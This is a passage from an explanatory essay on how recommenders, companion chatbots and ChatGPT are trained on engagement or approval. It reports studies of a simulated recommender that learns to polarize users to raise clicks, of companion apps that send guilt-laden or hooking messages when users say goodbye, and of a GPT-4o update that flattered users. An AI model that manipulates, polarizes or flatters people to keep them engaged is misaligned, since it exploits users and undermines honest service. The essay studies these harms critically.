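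It's hard to say how much of what people see today is chosen by reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about their current systems. Some have certainly used it. In 2023 Kuaishou's engineers reported launching a reinforcement-learning system for user retention throughout the app. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) cites Facebook's engineering papers as evidence that large platforms have begun to adopt reinforcement learning. But the code that X published in January 2026 still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. Many feeds probably mix the two approaches, and it would be a mistake to assume that every feed is trained to plan ahead.

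### Why a program might change its users

When later clicks count toward its score, a recommender can raise that score by learning what people like or by changing them so that they click more. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain this with two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. The recommender's records for the two are identical because they don't include these reasons, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

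Their causal diagram includes four things at each moment: the log of past recommendations and clicks, the next recommendation, the reward and the person's hidden interests. Arrows show what affects what. The program uses the log to choose a recommendation, the person's response changes the log, and the new log determines the reward. Designers have this route to the reward in mind. But arrows also run from the recommendation to the person's later interests, because reading can change what people care about, and from those interests to later clicks. A recommendation can therefore also affect the reward by changing the person's interests.

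Kasirzadeh and Evans call this problem user tampering. It is "learnable" when the program can affect people's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A program "exploits" it when, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. User tampering doesn't change the reward function. A click still earns one point, but the person clicks more often.

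To test whether a program would learn to do this, they ran a simulation with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q for each action in each situation. The program made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scored a point for every click. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

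Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the partisan users in their simulation to become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%, when they saw an article from the opposing side. This crucial effect was based on field research in which seeing opposing views on social media sometimes made people more polarized.

With left-wing users, the program spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarize the centrist user, whose interests it couldn't change. It followed the same strategy with more extreme users and with users who disliked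 centrist articles, though neither group had been in its training.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of a click, would get about 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first gets only 0.7 clicks but raises that chance to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

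The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the simulated world contained a way to earn reward by polarizing people and the program found it. The simulation can't show whether polarizing real people would also earn reward, or whether a program could learn to do it from noisy data on millions of videos. The researchers also compared the program with a crude alternative that recommended at random for a third of the session, then stuck with whatever had done best, and earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that deliberate polarization added little, even in a world built to allow it.

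Clicks can also rise without any user changing. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Krueger and colleagues, who pointed out that a recommender can attract more users who are easy to please. A platform's average user might then look more extreme over the years just because moderate users had left.

### Whose preferences should count

A program that changes people also makes it unclear what serving them means. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to another, and one reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of states of mind (θ), each with its own reward function. The machine's actions can move the person from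 one state of mind to another.

In the simplest example, a program can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. In that state, he would also object to being shown conspiracy theories later, once he believed in them. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

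Suppose the program adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. Doing nothing for H steps totals 10H. Exposing him every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, which totals −100 + 100(H − 1). Over two steps, exposure totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the program leaves him alone. Exposure totals 100 against 30 over three steps, and 800 against 100 over ten. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring program turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, against his original wishes.

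The outcome depends on which Bob keeps the score. Over three steps the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Always expose Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | +30 |

A recommender that counts clicks as they happen is closest to using Bob's present preferences. His final preferences are an even worse guide, because his initial objection is left out of the sum and exposure scores higher even over a single step.

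His initial preferences protect him here, but they can cause problems in other cases. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the program learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he recovered it would steer him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In another problem case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. A program that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now gives every further step a score of −10.

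One objection to the Bob example is that it adds up numbers from two different states of mind as if they were on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is questionable, but a program that sums clicks over time does add them up this way. Making natural Bob object more strongly doesn't solve the problem either. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, exposure would still have the higher total from the thirteenth step onwards.

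The paper also proves a more general result for people with two possible states of mind, where the machine's actions have predictable effects and a change from one state to the other can't be undone. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a program that maximizes the sum of present scores will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

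Shortening the horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. A program that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by using a step to convert Bob, but it still gains by serving clickbait, which attracts clicks now and reduces trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Perhaps the hardest problem is that good and bad influence can be mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI fitness trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she would be glad of it afterwards. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but no scoring rule based only on those numbers can recommend both. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing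 a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in both examples permits only doing nothing.

Franklin and colleagues consider how preferences change as well as the result. People have preferences about how their preferences form, and most would more readily accept a taste that came from learning or practice than one that came from a process they couldn't notice or understand. This is at least a reason to treat a music teacher and a feed differently when each leaves someone with a new taste.

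### Learned steering and side effects

Carroll and colleagues measure a machine's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing. Their definition covers accidental as well as strategic influence. In their example, a program rewarded for acting at random may change people considerably, even though the change doesn't raise its score. A ranker that predicts only the next click could do the same. It might fill a feed with angry posts because people reply to them, and readers might grow angrier even though the ranker's score didn't depend on that.

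Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploiting user tampering more narrowly, and their definition suggests a test. Engineers would train a second recommender in an environment where recommendations don't change people's interests, then compare its choices with the original's. This is easy in a simulation, but testing a real product would require a good model of how people's interests change on their own, which doesn't exist yet. Outsiders who compare two feeds can measure how much a feed changes people in total, but not whether the program learned to cause that change.

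The distinction is also less clear in practice. Suppose a ranker optimizes only one step ahead, but engineers test twenty versions of it and keep whichever brings the most people back after a month. They could end up keeping a version that happens to make people more dependent on the feed. Selection by a long-term metric would then have favoured a change in the users, even though no program planned it.

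A changed click rate doesn't prove that preferences changed in either case. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly, as any conscious or automatic process that produces a sense of liking or disliking, and they argue that preferences often follow behaviour. By that definition, a scrolling habit may already count as a changed preference. A stricter test would be whether the person still chooses differently once the feed is gone, and whether they say they want to.

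### What happens when researchers change the feed

Engagement and stated preference differ in real feeds, though not always. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) asked Twitter users in February 2023 to rate tweets that the ranking algorithm had picked for them and tweets from a newest-first timeline. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Users said they didn't want the political tweets the algorithm picked, but across all tweets they slightly preferred its choices. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more from their own political side.

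The study measured what people saw and how they felt about it, so it doesn't show whether their preferences changed over time. The largest experiments on that question took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied over 20,000 consenting users on each platform and moved a random group of them to newest-first feeds for three months. They report that this group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the usual feed, but they found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

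A companion study by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitude measures.

These results count against the idea that a few months of an engagement-ranked feed noticeably change the average person's politics. They don't show what years of it do. Everyone in the experiments had already used the ranked feeds, and their friends continued to. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the election period, so the ranked feed in the experiments may have differed somewhat from the usual one.

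Two later experiments on X did find changes in attitude. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. It showed some people fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others more. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. This is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect how people feel. But the researchers chose the order themselves, and a shift over ten days may not last.

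*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the product itself. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched from newest-first to ranked used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Neither their party identification nor their hostility towards the other party changed significantly.

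Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers argue that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the ranking stopped. If so, the null results from 2020 are less reassuring, because removing a ranked feed may not undo its earlier effects.

This is the best field evidence so far that a recommender can have a lasting effect on its users, though part of that effect is a change in which accounts they follow rather than in what they want. The effect also doesn't look much like user tampering. Nobody has shown that moving people to the right made them more profitable to recommend to, or that X's program would have chosen different posts if their opinions couldn't change. The ranking could have promoted posts that won engagement and changed opinions as a side effect.

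### What courts and regulators have found about design

Engineers have been open about what their recommenders are for. Zou and colleagues want users to stay longer and return repeatedly, and Xue and colleagues want them to use a product as often as possible. American courts have begun to consider the separate question of whether companies meant to create compulsive use.

Meta and Google lost the first such case to reach trial, K.G.M. v. Meta, in March 2026. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as finding the companies liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive. Negligence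 means a failure to take reasonable care, so that finding alone doesn't establish that anyone meant to make her addicted. The verdict concerns one person's injuries, and other juries could disagree.

The next two young plaintiffs whose cases the court had picked as tests either settled or withdrew their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies it had sued (NTV, *Sonsuz kaydırma davası. Meta genç davacıyla mahkemede anlaştı*, 2026). In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and promised changes to Instagram and Facebook.

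In October two more teenagers settled with Meta just before their trial was due to begin. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and by the end of the month only Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was still expected to face trial in their case. The teenagers blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that began when they were children. These remain allegations because the settlements involved no ruling on the facts, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. In a separate case that month, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta, which The Korea Times reports was for misleading statements about data privacy and hate speech.

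European regulators have targeted the feed more directly. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, and argued that TikTok keeps rewarding users with new content, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts them on autopilot. TikTok rejected the finding and can answer the Commission's case before any final decision on whether it broke the law.

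The Commission's theory is that the app's output reinforces scrolling by rewarding it, so people scroll more. A recommender can do this without having learned to change anyone's preferences, and a regulator can object to the reinforcement without proving that the recommender has learned to do so.

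## Companion apps trained to keep users talking

Companion apps offer chatbots that play friends, mentors, partners or fictional characters. Unlike a feed, which mostly ranks posts that other people made, a companion app generates every message its user receives, so the company can select each reply for its effect on that user. Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, and tend to earn more when people stay longer. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, published an unusually frank account of how it trained a chatbot to hold people's attention.

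### Replies picked to lengthen the conversation

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining. They assumed that captivated users would talk longer and come back more often. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team derived its training labels from users' behavior.

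The team started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a reward model to score possible replies:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h)

Here r is a possible reply and h is the conversation before it. The label y is 1 if the reply was engaging and 0 if it wasn't, so R(r) is the predicted probability that the reply will engage the user.

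Software could work out most of these labels from the logs. Under the simplest rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. If K is 2 and the chatbot gives ten replies before the user leaves, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another rule gave a reply a 0 if the user pressed the app's retry button, which asks for a different answer, and a 1 if they didn't. The team also tried combining the two rules, and using the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies.

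The labels are crude. The last two replies are marked down even when a user leaves only because dinner is ready, and a reply that annoys a user is marked up if they stay to argue.

The reward model didn't change the chatbot itself. For each message from the user, the chatbot generated four different replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Suppose someone writes that they have had a long day and are about to go to bed, and the scores (invented here) are as follows:

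| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of two more messages and no retry |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope tomorrow is easier." | 0.35 |
| "Work can be hard sometimes." | 0.41 |
| "What made it such a long day?" | 0.62 |
| "Something strange happened to me today too. Can I tell you?" | 0.71 |

The app shows the last reply. If the predictions are right, the user keeps talking 71% of the time, compared with 52% if the app picked a reply at random. The first reply may be the kindest, but the score doesn't account for sleep. If the user asks to hear the story and then responds to it, the log records a success, and a reward model trained on that log will tend to score similar hooks higher.

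Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of its chatbot. It compared the groups on mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent per session, and on day-30 retention, the share of new users who used the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The length tests usually ran for about twelve hours, while the retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for a month.

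Irvine and colleagues report in their abstract that the method increased conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that share to 13%. The largest increase in length reported in the main text is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J.

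The abstract suggests that the longer conversations led to the higher retention. The month-long test doesn't fit that very well:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on the label that most increased conversation length produced the smallest gain in retention. Pressing retry is a fairly deliberate complaint, so a model that learned to avoid prompting it may have given people replies they liked better. Some of the extra return visits may therefore reflect a better product rather than compulsion.

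About 84% of star ratings were the top mark, and a reward model trained to predict that mark had no clear effect on conversation length. Training on conversation logs did lengthen conversations. Each tenfold increase in the number of logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5.

Chai chose which number to raise, and users trained the reward model by talking, leaving or pressing a button. The selected replies then rewarded some users enough to bring them back. The reward model was lastingly changed, but for users the test shows only that more of them returned while the app was still selecting replies. To test for a lasting habit, Chai would have had to stop selecting replies and see whether those users still came back more often, much as Allcott and colleagues checked for a lasting effect after their payments ended.

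Irvine and colleagues hoped to build a "fly-wheel" in which new conversations would keep retraining both the reward model and the chatbot. Their paper can't show whether Chai later built it or how Chai picks replies today. Outsiders can study current apps only by talking to them.

### What the apps send when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's response.

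On five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses were manipulative by the researchers' definition: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic, used in about a third of these cases, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other responses implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user to stop them from leaving. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, sent no manipulative responses.

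The audit doesn't explain where these messages came from. A company might have written them into its instructions, training on engagement might have favoured them, or the language model could have learned them from needy characters in fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye however the company trains its model. Chai, the only one of these companies whose training on conversation length is described above, had the lowest rate of such messages among the five, so that kind of training doesn't necessarily produce clingy farewells.

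De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In their first experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built for the study, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective tactic was a hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

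All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The researchers' headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but the absolute increase is smaller than that suggests because hardly anyone wrote anything after a polite goodbye.

The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read the message. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. After all five tactics, anger helped explain why people wrote more, though it didn't make them stay longer. Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained the effect. Among those who kept writing, about 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

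A second experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. After fifteen minutes, people who received it scored 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 52 for those who got a polite goodbye. The two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at 57 and 58. The evidence for why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that they stayed, because the researchers could randomly assign the messages but not curiosity or expected enjoyment.

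Chai's simplest rule could count the angry replies in the first experiment as signs of engagement. Tracking users for longer would correct some of this. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The needy message scored 70 out of 100 and the one describing physical restraint scored 74, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hook scored only 43, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company that measured retention over a month might learn to drop the needy messages and keep the hook.

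### Levels to unlock

Some companion apps more openly reward users for continuing to talk. In July 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, added an anime-style companion called Ani to its Grok app. According to press reports, chatting with Ani raised an affection score, and higher scores unlocked more sexual content.

Ani's unlockable levels are closer to a ratio schedule than likes are, because talking more brings the next level sooner. They also make the reward easy to identify, which is hard to do in an ordinary conversation. But a designer can write fixed rules for unlocking levels in advance, and the press descriptions don't establish that xAI trained the model on how long people talked to Ani. The product therefore reinforces its users, but there is no clear evidence that their conversations trained the model.

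### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) followed people for four weeks to see how they responded to a chatbot designed to befriend them.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that went with "relationship-seeking" behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They could add this pattern at different strengths, written λ (lambda). At λ = +1 the model was very warm, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

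The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 3 points and ratings of the cold versions had risen.

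The team measured attachment by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. By the end, people who had talked with a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the model's warmth made no clear difference to their intentions a month later.

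Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, like the one Berridge described. But sadness at parting measures wanting only indirectly, and it rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The trial also set how often people talked, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to talk more. The stronger intention to seek companionship is perhaps the best evidence so far that a companion can shift users' preferences, but the team measured it at the end of the four weeks, not later.

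They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. Both went up in 45% of people, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would fall into each of the four groups by chance, so the 23% means little by itself, and the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

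People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, when its warmth was set to about λ = 0.5, while the warmest version put some of them off. The team had another AI model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to about λ = 0.28. Most of the 100 models were general assistants, and the trend doesn't show why developers made them warmer. But a company that compared versions after a single conversation would overestimate how much people would like the warmer ones a month later.

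### Whether companions make people less lonely

In this trial, using a warm version for four weeks instead of a cold one had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Other studies have found benefits, mostly over short periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which talking with a companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In one survey the review cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. A survey can't confirm that the app had this effect, but the users' reports are a reason not to treat time spent with a companion as harmful in itself.

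In another study, students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely than those who texted a companion chatbot. The comparison may have favoured the humans, because the student pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Flourish, the app that sent no manipulative farewells, did well in a randomized trial. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students asked to use it at least twice a week for six weeks used it on about 3.5 days a week. Loneliness fell over the semester in the control group too, but it fell faster among students who had the app. They also reported somewhat more positive feelings by the end. So a companion app can help people without trying to stop them from leaving, at least over six weeks.

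In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

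People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their initial loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have used it more.

People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, yet for a given amount of use they were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This counts against the idea that a warmer chatbot always makes people more dependent. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which the voice itself affected. The advantage of the voice versions over text also faded among heavier users.

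Participants in the trial also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, while some people spend whole evenings with a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed committed users over a longer period, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but they couldn't assign people to have a companion, so the link may instead arise because people whose friendships are already fading are more likely to keep using one.

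*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) avoids that problem with a randomized trial. It recruited people who were willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week, then used a browser extension to block the services for a random group. That group became less lonely and socialized more. The trial covered general assistants, though, and people deeply attached to a chatbot might have turned down the $40.

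### Laws on companion design

Lawmakers have begun to regulate several of these features, mostly for children. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not most customer service and video game bots, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, according to Jones Walker's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025).

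A reminder every three hours does little to counter replies chosen to keep someone talking for another two minutes. A newer California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors and regulates more of the chatbot's design. By default, companies must turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They must also limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

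Colorado has targeted rewards like Ani's levels. Its House Bill 1263, signed in May 2026, bars companies from giving minors points or rewards that encourage them to use a chatbot. It also requires reasonable measures against statements that "simulate emotional dependence". Some bereaved parents opposed the bill. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes a couple who said the bill would create a "false sense of safety" and let the industry regulate itself.

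China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, apply to adults as well as children. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An exit button would partly meet that aim, but participants in the farewell experiments had one too, and a well-timed message still delayed them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) summarizes an earlier draft that would also have barred designs meant to replace social contact and required an alert after two hours of use.

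New York comes closest to regulating which goals companies train companions to pursue. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 bans companions from using twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature with minors, starting in January 2027. These include flattery, emotional appeals and the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Companies also can't optimize engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safety guardrails, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). That wording seems to allow companies to optimize for engagement as long as doing so doesn't override the guardrails.

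The law may also be hard to enforce, because it doesn't define terms such as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). The question "What made it such a long day?" could be either, depending on why the system produced it.

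## The ChatGPT update trained on user approval in 2025

Chai's reward model learned from how long people kept talking, while OpenAI's ChatGPT learns partly from whether people say they like its replies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised terrible ideas and egged people on when they were angry. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, partly blaming user feedback in both. Researchers call this excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

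### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then turns it into an assistant. The model learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then uses a set of reward signals to score the model's own replies. This training changes the chatbot itself, whereas Chai's system only chose between finished replies.

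Companies usually pay raters for the human part of the score. A rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices, much as PrefRec's reward model learned from histories of app use.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

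An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total score for a reply is

(1 − w) × main score + w × user approval

where w is the share of the total that comes from the thumbs. An honest reply has a main score of 0.7 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.66 to 0.58. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.62. The order flips when w passes one third, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which reply the training favours, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

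OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI says that remembering earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

User approval had probably shaped GPT-4o well before April. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes an internal method called "local user preference optimization". In a passage that ziyunli quotes on a personal blog, people involved in training the model say ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and learned from their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not get noticeably better at science or reasoning,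 but users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff. This account relies entirely on unnamed sources.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of the model's behavior, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release was specifically for it.

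Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt that this version was slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy by name. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the figures were positive, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes measures that the figures may have included. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred the replies of a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, and a member of that team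 said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company at the time. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

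If the four employees are right, OpenAI chose the winning version partly by whether users came back daily, even though the known training signal was approval. This would resemble engineers testing twenty versions of a feed and keeping the one that brings the most people back.

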